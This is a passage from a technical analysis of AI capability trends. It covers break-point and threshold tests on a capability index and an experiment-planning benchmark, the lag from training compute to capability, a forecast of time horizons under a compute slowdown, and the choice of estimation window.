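A smooth-transition model needs observations from the middle of the change, since points well before or after it contain little information about $\kappa$. A year-long transition would include only four of the 13 quarters. Thresholds are also hard to locate when the trend changes slope without a jump. The error of the usual estimate then shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

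The Markov-switching model avoids the problem of a rising threshold variable, but estimating it requires data in which regimes begin and end. If the fast regime began in April 2024, the ECI record since then covers eight quarter-to-quarter steps with no return to the slow regime. That is consistent, at the 95% level, with any probability of return from 0 to 31% a quarter. Fast periods would last about ten months on average at 31% and forever at 0%. Epoch AI's older and less certain data may contain one such return, after GPT-4 in 2023.

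The ECI series is small for any of these models. It has 18 records, or 23 if reasoning and non-reasoning AI models are counted separately, and fitting a seven-parameter model would mean dividing them between two regimes. Ma and colleagues test their estimates on simulated series of 500 to 2,000 observations. At one record every 53 days, 500 ECI records would take 73 years to accumulate.

A more promising approach is to use AI models from many developers, including those behind the frontier. Developers reach a given amount of compute or ECI score at different times, so weak recent models can help separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of a date. But developers copy each other's methods, and some train on the outputs of stronger models. A method that spreads through the industry within a few months can still look like a threshold.

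### A regime that analysts can observe

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models avoids most of these difficulties because the regime is known in advance. It has only four parameters and no threshold or delay to search for. None of the seven other curves in Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison was a threshold, smooth-transition or Markov-switching model.

The ordinary Chow test therefore applies. One line through all 23 record-setting models leaves an RSS of 292, and separate lines for the two types leave 48. The resulting $F$ is 49, against a 5% critical value of 3.5. People still chose the regimes with hindsight, but the two types overlap in time, which makes the result more convincing than a split by date alone would be. Five non-reasoning models set records for their type after o1-mini came out, and all of them stayed close to the non-reasoning trend.

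The overlap lasts only about half a year, though, and the non-reasoning slope after that is an extrapolation. The two types may also be becoming less distinct. The non-reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.0 in July 2025, more than the reasoning model o1-mini had scored ten months earlier. If developers use reasoning models to train non-reasoning ones, the non-reasoning regime will gradually take on properties of the reasoning regime, and a fixed label will no longer describe it well.

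### TasteVal and the break at GPT-5.2

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures how well AI models plan experiments. Their analysis comes close to a threshold regression on real AI data, because they tested the results for a break against both release date and the ECI. The eight tasks are open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning an existing model, and are kept secret so that developers can't train on them.

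The AI model under test acts as a Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each tested model makes six attempts per task. Each attempt can use one H100, a high-end graphics processor, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

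The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours on the processor to reach a score and the AI model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert matched its final score after about three of the 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

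Three of the 20 AI models were behind the frontier when they came out, so the trend covers the other 17. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a break at each release date that left at least three models on either side. The $F$ statistic peaked at 26.5 for GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. They simulated 3,000 series without a break, and fewer than one in 1,000 had a peak that high. The estimated doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

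The acceleration is more certain than its date. When the researchers resampled the tasks and attempts and repeated the search, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4, three months later, in 20%. They also varied the method, for example by comparing every AI model directly with the human experts. A break appeared in at least 91% of the samples under every variation except leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%.

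Part of the change is a jump. Separate lines fitted to the early and late published multipliers differ by a factor of about 1.5 on the day GPT-5.2 came out, and they cross about two months earlier, in October 2025. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to the same month, but the match may be a coincidence because the early line is based on so few models.

#### A date or a level of capability

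Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the search using the ECI instead of the release date. The trend broke at the same model, whose score in their data is 153.5. The peak $F$ was 14.5, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.003. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points below that score and every 4.6 points from that score up.

Faster general progress explains only a small part of the acceleration. If AI models had become better at planning experiments only because general progress sped up, the multiplier would have doubled sooner, but each doubling would still have taken the same number of ECI points. Instead, the number of points per doubling fell by a factor of 3.4, while the doubling time became 4.7 times shorter. The ratio of the two, about 1.4, is roughly how much faster the ECI scores of the tested models were rising after the break. The rest of the acceleration is specific to planning experiments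 or to the way TasteVal measures it.

The second search doesn't show whether the change depended on capability or happened at a particular time. The six models released before GPT-5.2 are also the six with the lowest ECI scores, so both searches compare the same six models with the same 11. AI models may need a score of about 153 before they can learn from a long series of experiments, or developers may have begun to train their models on research tasks in late 2025, in which case the score is incidental.

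Longer reasoning is another possible cause that depends on the date. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly every reasoning model at its highest setting, and the newest models tend to offer higher ones. The setting makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5's multiplier, for example, rises from 0.58 on low effort to 1.29 on maximum effort. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both ran at a setting called "high", and GPT-5.2's multiplier was still more than twice as large (0.28 against 0.12), so the setting alone is unlikely to explain the jump.

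Two Kimi models that Jaffe and Sherburn left out of the trend, both from the Chinese developer Moonshot, suggest that capability is a better guide to the multiplier than release date alone. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, after the break date, but scores only 148.2 on the ECI. Its multiplier is 0.09, while the frontier trend by date predicts about 0.3. The slow trend by ECI score predicts 0.10, which is consistent with a capability threshold, but the steep ECI trend for recent models, extended down to 148, predicts 0.12 and fits about as well. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has an ECI score of 157.3 and a multiplier of 0.45. The steep ECI trend predicts about 0.5, and the trend by date predicts 1.1. These two models can't show whether the link between capability and the multiplier changed at a threshold or at a date.

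A recent but much weaker AI model would better test whether the change depends on capability or date. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, scores 142.4. If the change depends on capability, the model's multiplier should be about 0.08, as for an older model with the same score. If the relationship changed for all models in late 2025, the multiplier should be about 0.05, based on the steep trend. The interval for a single model is wider than that difference, so the test would need several such models, but they are cheap to run.

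Other results from the same experiments look more gradual. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Solutions that changed the structure of a known method were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven months after the break, and none contained a new invention. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked AI models to predict the results of experiments, and the models' errors have shrunk fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo. If there was a threshold at GPT-5.2, it had no obvious effect on these skills.

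#### Why the final score shows no clear break

The ratio of the final score to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This ratio can give a different result from the compute multiplier because the last few hours of an attempt usually improve the score much less than the first few.

| | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
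| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the final score rose by a factor of 1.7 and the compute multiplier by a factor of about 4. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose by a similar factor of 1.6, but the multiplier rose by a factor of 8. The expert's score improves slowly near its best value, so a slightly better score corresponds to many more hours of computation. Steady improvement in scores could therefore appear as an acceleration in the compute multiplier.

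Jaffe and Sherburn's check with shorter attempts is consistent with this explanation. When they cut off every attempt after ten hours, before returns had diminished as much, the doubling times of the two measures moved closer together. The doubling time of the final score fell to 11.6 months, and the recent doubling time of the compute multiplier got longer.

But the final score may have sped up as well. Its $F$ statistic also peaks at GPT-5.2, with a value of 7.2 and a p-value of 0.12. Separate lines through the published scores give doubling times of about 28 months before GPT-5.2 and 11 months from then on. With this much scatter, 17 models aren't enough to distinguish such a change from chance, so the result is only weak evidence against an acceleration.

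### Placebo dates

Many dates look like plausible turning points in hindsight because AI companies release important products every few months. A placebo test checks whether the data change more at the dates of supposed milestones than at ordinary dates. If the data don't, the milestones probably didn't cause the changes.

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested whether the relationship between AI patents and Google searches about AI in the United States changed during 2022. These data measure innovation and public attention, so the result has no direct bearing on AI capability, but the same method could be applied to capability data. For each month of 2022, the study compared one model of the surrounding 24 months with separate models of the 12 months before and the 12 months after. Four of the months contained a milestone: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White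 House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight months were placebos.

The test did not confirm the milestones. February, a placebo month, had the highest score, and ChatGPT's month came 11th out of 12. Rafe and Das write that no milestone reached the top three, although their own table puts DALL-E 2 second. This discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because the four milestones' average rank is 6.75 and chance alone would give 6.5. In 10 of the 12 months, splitting the data made the overall fit worse.

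But the design had little chance of finding a sharp break. Windows for neighbouring months share almost all their data, so a real change in April would also raise the scores for February and March, which the design treats as placebos. Patent applications in the United States usually become public 18 months after filing, so inventions inspired by ChatGPT would mostly have appeared after the window closed.

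The same check on the ECI gives stronger evidence of a break at the arrival of reasoning models. Among the 13 release dates that leave at least three records on each side, o1-mini's has the highest $F$. If the milestone were unrelated to the break and every date were equally likely to rank first, this would happen one time in 13, or about 8%. With so few records, the check cannot reach the usual 5% level even when the milestone ranks first.

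## Measuring the lag from compute to capability

To measure the lag, an analyst needs a date when compute growth changed pace and a capability series covering the years around it.

### Whether compute has changed pace

The clearest break in training compute came around 2010, when researchers began training large neural networks. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An addendum extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, close to the rate at which computer chips improved.

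Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems, compared with 15 in the original OpenAI analysis. They found the same acceleration but slower growth afterwards.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
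| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

The two studies start the modern era in different years, 2012 and 2010, and the data are insufficient to determine which is right. Compute did not jump at either date, and moving the start from 2010 to 2012 changes the modern doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The larger dataset has just seven systems from 2010 and 2011, too few to date the change in trend that precisely.

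The break in late 2015 is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues argue that a separate group of very large models appeared with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Their compute started 100 to 1,000 times above the earlier trend and then grew more slowly. This would explain why earlier estimates conflict. Growth looked very fast up to 2018, while the first giant models were arriving, but Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017. However, Sevilla and colleagues chose the large models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule, and are not confident in the distinction. Among models that set a compute record, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

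Neither date helps to measure the lag, because METR's time horizons begin in 2019 and Epoch AI's extended capability index in December 2021. A useful break would have to be more recent, but training compute seems to have grown steadily since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six), doubling every 5.2 months.

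Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also reports some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

#### The best model is not always the largest

A steady trend in the largest training runs can hide changes in the runs that produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model OpenAI trained with less compute than its predecessor.

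The explanation is a change in how developers use compute. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything after it, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods that appeared around September 2024 made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because it ran more experiments.

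The estimated capability gain per doubling of compute depends heavily on the choice of compute series. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points in 29 months. At a growth rate of five times a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 50-fold over that period, or 5.6 doublings. But most of the best-performing models of those years used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which is fewer than 1.6 doublings. The ECI therefore rose by about 4 points per doubling on the first series and at least 15 on the second.

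For 2026 the problem is worse, because developers of closed models do not disclose enough to estimate their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on these models are limited after early 2025, and the largest training run Epoch AI lists is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. New models also take time to enter the database. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put this delay at a few months and excluded all of 2024 to avoid it. Analysts who include the most recent, incomplete data will tend to find a slowdown at the end of any compute series.

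Company spending is easier to follow. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But this spending covers compute for both research and serving customers, so it can grow faster because of customer demand alone.

### From a chip order to a released model

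Several stages separate a decision to buy chips from the release of a model, and there are published estimates of how long only some of them take. Most of the estimates for the early stages come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Renting chips, up to about $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
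| Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre and its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |
| Installing chips after delivery | Weeks to 3 months |
| Experiments | Rarely disclosed |
| Final training run | Up to about 9 months |
| Post-training, testing and release | Rarely disclosed |

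Individual projects can be much faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI's newer figure for gigawatt-scale data centres is about 2.1 years.

Even the short installation stage affects the data. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. The equivalent of about 16 million was running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. A regression on chip sales would therefore mix an older, longer lag with a newer, shorter one.

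Experiments probably have the longest lag of any use of compute, because their results may not benefit a model until the next one or the one after it. They also use a large share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $3 billion on training compute, part of which went to trial runs for models that it later trained in full.

According to Epoch AI, training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects developers to stop lengthening them at around nine months for economic reasons, a limit the trend would reach in about 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).

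Post-training then requires more experiments, and its tasks and data take time to design. Developers seldom reveal how long this takes, or how long they test a finished model. METR's assessment included three unreleased Anthropic models. The earliest finished training in July 2026 and had still not been released about three months later.

The total lag depends on where the count starts. Suppose a data centre takes 18 months to build, its chips take two months to install, the training run takes six, and post-training and testing take four. The lag is then 30 months from the order, 10 months from the day the chips start running, and four months from the end of the training run.

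In the most obvious dataset, Sevilla and colleagues plot training compute by each system's publication date. A model's compute and its capability score then have the same date, so the lag between them is zero by construction. To find a real lag, an analyst has to use a measure with an earlier date, such as chip deliveries, data-centre capacity or spending.

### Why steady growth hides the lag

Even perfect data on compute would not reveal the lag as long as compute grows at a constant rate. Suppose capability $y$ depends on the compute available $L$ years earlier,

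$$y(t) = a + b\log_2 C(t-L),$$

and compute doubles $g$ times a year, so that $\log_2 C(t) = c + gt$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$y(t) = (a + bc - bgL) + bg\,t.$$

The lag $L$ appears only in the intercept, not in the slope $bg$, and the intercept also contains the unknown $a$. With 5 index points per doubling and two doublings a year, a lag of one year lowers the line by 10 points. An analyst who assumes no lag will estimate $a$ to be 10 points lower, and the two models will make identical predictions for as long as growth is steady. The delay parameter of a threshold model is hard to estimate for a similar reason.

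A changing lag can affect the slope of the capability trend. Epoch AI's lead-time analysis estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. If orders grow 2.2 times a year, which was OpenAI's recent pace by that estimate, the lead time lengthens by about four months every year. Orders placed 12 months apart then arrive 16 months apart, so deliveries grow only 1.8 times a year. Capability growth would slow by a quarter even if orders kept growing at the same rate.

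That estimate is rough. A later passage in the same analysis gives eight months per tenfold increase, with four months also plausible. Data-centre records show no sign of the slowdown so far. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which multiplies capacity by 3.3 each year.

#### What a slowdown in compute would reveal

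With a constant lag, only a change in $g$ can show how long it is. Suppose that compute growth falls from 4 times a year to 2 times, from two doublings to one, and that the lag is one year. At 5 points per doubling, the index should slow from 10 points a year to 5. For the first 12 months nothing happens, because the models released in that time depend on compute from before the slowdown. The index then starts to fall behind its old line, and after 24 months it is 5 points below it. In general, if growth falls from $g_1$ to $g_2$ at time 0, the gap at time $t$ is

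$$b(g_1-g_2)\max(0,\,t-L).$$

An analyst can estimate the lag by subtracting the date when compute slowed from the date of the bend in the index, but both dates are uncertain. If the slope changes by 5 points a year, a one-point error in the height of the later line moves the estimated lag by 2.4 months. The 2024 acceleration was a slope change of about 7 points a year in Epoch AI's connected fit, and the 90% interval for its date covers 17 months. A lag estimated from that date would be at least as uncertain.

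Growth in global chip sales slowed after 2023 from 6 times a year to 2.5 times, or from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. This allows a rough test of the lag. If frontier capability followed chip sales one year later, growth in the ECI should have slowed to about 7 points a year from early 2025. Instead, the record ECI score rose by 19.8 points from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 13.4 points a year.

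This rules out the simplest version of the idea, but not a one-year lag. Developers use all the chips in operation, not just new ones, and the total in operation slows later than sales do. The leading companies have also taken a growing share of that total. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so at the company level there was no slowdown in compute that could have later slowed capability.

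Better opportunities to measure the lag may come soon. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with a 20% share, and their compute grows fourfold each year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. Well before their share reached 100%, their growth would have to slow or the whole industry's would have to speed up.

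The limit on the length of training runs could produce a smaller bend. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Compute would then double a fifth fewer times each year, which would slow the ECI from 14 points a year to about 11 if the index rises in proportion to the number of doublings. With a new record every 53 days, it would take about ten months after the bend to distinguish the two slopes. Developers could avoid the bend by using more chips per run.

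### When the lag is spread over many months

A single lag is a simplification. When new chips start running, a developer may use some of them to finish post-training a model that comes out next month, and others for experiments that pay off two years later. Several developers on different schedules spread the effect further. A distributed-lag model describes this with a set of weights:

$$y(t) = a + b\sum_i w_i \log_2 C(t-i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

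Here $w_i$ is the share of the effect that arrives after $i$ months. If the effect of the same slowdown as before, from two doublings a year to one, is spread evenly over 24 months, the average lag is still one year.

| Months after compute slows | Gap below the old line, single lag of 12 months | Gap, effect spread over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
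| 24 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 36 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The spread turns the sharp bend into a gradual one, so a gradual bend in capability is no evidence that its cause changed gradually. The two columns never differ by more than 1.3 points, which is about the usual scatter of a single ECI record, so even a clean halving of compute growth would not reveal the shape of the lag. The average lag is easier to estimate, because by month 24 the gap depends only on the average.

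The effect is also harder to detect early on, as the second column shows. At month 12, half of the effect on the growth rate is already present, but the index is barely more than a point below its old trend line. Someone who checked then would probably conclude that compute growth doesn't matter.

### Regressions on growth rates and the problem with levels

The standard way to estimate the weights is a distributed-lag regression. If $\Delta y_t$ is the gain in the index during quarter $t$ and $\Delta x_t$ is the number of times that compute doubled in that quarter, the equation is

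$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta_0 \Delta x_t + \beta_1 \Delta x_{t-1} + \dots + \beta_k \Delta x_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Each $\beta_i$ is the effect of compute growth $i$ quarters ago. Their sum is the total effect of a doubling of compute, and the average lag is $\sum i\beta_i / \sum\beta_i$. If the estimates were 0, 1, 3 and 1 points for lags of zero to three quarters, a doubling would eventually add 5 points, with an average lag of two quarters.

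Steady growth causes the same problem in this equation. If $\Delta x$ is the same every quarter, every term on the right is a constant, and the regression cannot separate the $\beta$s from each other or from $\alpha$. If $\Delta x$ changes only slowly, neighbouring terms are nearly identical, and the regression might assign 9 points to one quarter and −4 to the next when the true values are 3 and 2.

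The sample is also too small. The ECI record provides 13 quarterly gains up to June 2026, and lags of up to two years would require ten coefficients. Economists reduce the number of coefficients by assuming a shape for the lag weights. The Koyck model needs only two parameters because each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before it, but it is a poor choice here because it makes the effect strongest in the first quarter, before a developer could have trained anything. The Almon method puts the weights on a smooth curve such as a parabola, which needs three parameters and can rise and then fall. With 13 observations, though, the assumed curve would largely determine the answer.

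Cross-correlation is a simpler check. The analyst computes the correlation between capability growth now and compute growth $k$ quarters ago,

$$r(k) = \text{corr}(\Delta y_t,\, \Delta x_{t-k}),$$

for several values of $k$, and takes the $k$ with the highest correlation as the estimated lag. With 13 quarters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to stand out from chance at the usual 5% level. Trying nine lags raises the chance of at least one false hit to as much as 37%, so this search needs a stricter threshold for the same reason as a search over break dates. It also suffers from the way in which release dates move gains from one quarter to another, which can shift the peak by a quarter without any change in the real lag.

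Both methods use growth rates because levels give misleading results. Two series that rise steadily are strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. Measured at the 14 quarter-ends from March 2023 to June 2026, the ECI record has a correlation of 0.97 with the calendar date, and so with the logarithm of anything that grows at a constant rate, such as a savings account with fixed interest. Shifting a straight line in time leaves it straight, so the correlation is 0.97 at every lag. A chart that lines up log compute with capability after a 12-month shift would therefore look just as convincing with a shift of zero or 30 months.

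Regressions on levels can still be useful if two series wander but repeatedly return to the same relation with each other. Economists call such series cointegrated. Tests for cointegration need data in which the series move apart and come back together, which short series with nearly constant growth rarely provide.

Researchers could also measure the lag from recorded dates instead of using the regression. If developers reported when each cluster started running, when each training run began and ended, and when testing finished, researchers could calculate the direct part of the lag by subtraction. This would still leave out the benefit of experiments to later models, which would have to be estimated with a theoretical model.

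### Forecasting time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built such a model to predict what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute growth slowed. It has two equations. The time horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by an index of algorithmic quality $A$:

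$$Y = F(AC).$$

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how much more progress a developer gets from more experiments, and $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better.

Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experiments grow faster than ideas get harder to find, algorithmic progress speeds up until $A^{\beta}$ keeps pace with $E^{\lambda}$. From then on, $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $E$. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate $g$, the growth rate of the time horizon is

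$$\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. As long as $\epsilon$ is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Compute matters in two ways in this model, because it trains larger models and also pays for the experiments that improve the algorithms.

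#### The data behind the model

The historical data cover OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues took the company's research spending from its early tax filings and from Epoch AI, and converted dollars to FLOP by guessing chip types, prices and usage. On a log scale, compute and time horizon both follow roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

They then checked whether $\epsilon$ is constant, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that share the same algorithms, so differences within a family should mostly reflect compute. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from other benchmarks. The Llama results came directly from METR's tasks, but the testing was less careful than usual.

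A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation within groups, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The time horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the large ones used their compute less efficiently. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training loss, the single slope explained 95% of that variation.

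They estimate $\epsilon$ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone makes the time horizon 1.37 times as long. A separate 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Whitfill puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Together, the two estimates imply that doubling both kinds of compute makes the time horizon about 1.85 times as long. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, that is about 4.4 ECI points per doubling of both kinds of compute, close to the figure in the invented examples above.

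The model also estimates that algorithmic progress over the same period had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 3.5 each year. The 95% interval is very wide, from about 1.9 to 37.

#### From 2029 to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying projected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They use OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assume that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards. Under these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

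If the old trend continued, AI models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. The slowdown would delay an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by seven years.

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. Halving the growth rate lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 14, so each doubling that remains when the slowdown begins adds 7 months to the delay. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings behind its 50% horizon. With a gap of that size, the 80% milestone would arrive about two years after the 50% one on the old trend, and about four years after it at the slower rate.

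The forecast is also sensitive to the returns to compute. In a version where $\epsilon$ falls as models get larger, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

#### Objections to the forecast

The historical data are weak evidence that compute drives the time horizon, since any two steady exponential trends would show the same pattern. The causal claim comes from the two equations, and the only other evidence for it comes from two families of models. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that a constant $\epsilon$ would also be consistent with other theories. Both families lack the reasoning training that most of the best models now have, so $\epsilon$ may differ for the models in the forecast.

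The assumption that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress is more contentious. It leaves out researchers, although adding human researchers changes the result little. In a version of the model where OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result far more, but the model explicitly excludes the possibility that they speed up progress without more compute. That exclusion looks less safe now than in 2025, because METR found that faster compute scaling did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration and attributed most of it to AI.

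The 2024 acceleration in horizon growth also fits the theory poorly. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, it can speed up only if compute grows faster, but training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. The extra compute could have gone into experiments, which data on training compute don't capture, but the arrival of reasoning models is a simpler explanation.

Faster progress also affects the 2033 date. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, from February 2026, is 3.8 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach that length around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown could delay it. The paper is more reliable for calculating the effect of a slowdown than for predicting dates.

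Whitfill and colleagues also leave out the lag. They assume that changes in compute affect the time horizon immediately, and say in a footnote that there must be some delay in reality. A lag would keep progress on the fast trend for longer after compute slows. If growth falls from $g_1$ to $g_2$, a lag of $L$ years brings forward every milestone that falls after the bend by

$$L\left(\frac{g_1}{g_2}-1\right)$$

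years. With a one-year lag and half the growth, a milestone in 2033 would move to 2032, and if growth fell to a third, it would move to 2031.

Their second equation already contains a delay of this kind, because algorithmic progress takes time to adjust to a new rate of experiments. They ignore it, arguing that its half-life is months while compute grows quickly and only slightly longer after a slowdown. Whether the half-life is that short depends on $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and growth in experiment compute slows from 4 times a year to 2 times. Under the equation, the rate of algorithmic progress completes half of its decline in seven months, but a third of the decline remains after one year and a seventh after two. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, all of these times double. The compute slowdown would then slow capability growth gradually over several years, even if developers released every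 model on the day they finished training it.

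## Forecasting when the trend may have changed

A forecaster who suspects a recent break in the trend has to decide how much of the older data to use. A line fitted only to the data after the break has the right slope on average, but with so few points, the slope can be far off by chance (variance). A line fitted to the whole series is less affected by chance, but its slope mixes the old growth rate with the new one (bias).

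### How much of the past to use

Forecasters usually discard data from before a break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this can make forecasts worse. Keeping the older data helps most when the break is small or recent, or when the series became noisier afterwards.

Suppose an analyst predicts next quarter's gain in an index by averaging past gains. The average covers $n_1$ quarters before the break and $n_2$ after it. The true gain per quarter changed by $\Delta$ at the break, and individual quarters scatter around it with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A formula that Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive for this case gives the expected squared error of the average as

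$$\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\,\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

The bias is on the left and the variance on the right. With only the newer data, $n_1$ is zero and the error is $\sigma^2/n_2$. Comparing the two shows that the full series gives the better forecast whenever

$$|\Delta| < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated change, so an analyst should ignore a real break smaller than one standard error.

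The quarterly gains of the ECI record since April 2024 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With eight quarters before a break and two after it, an analyst who starts from a rate of 14 points a year can expect these errors:

| True rise in the growth rate | Typical error, last two quarters only | Typical error, all ten quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 points a year | 3.0 points a year |
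| 40% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 10.3 |

For the 40% rise, a compromise that keeps just one of the old quarters has an error of 4.1, lower than both alternatives. The example treats quarterly gains as independent, but an unusually high record raises one quarter's gain and lowers the next, so real averages are steadier than the table implies.

But the forecaster doesn't know $\Delta$. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) points out that the date of a recent break may be easy to identify while its size is not, and that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest using at least two to three observations per estimated parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six records, which would take about seven to ten months to accumulate at the recent pace.

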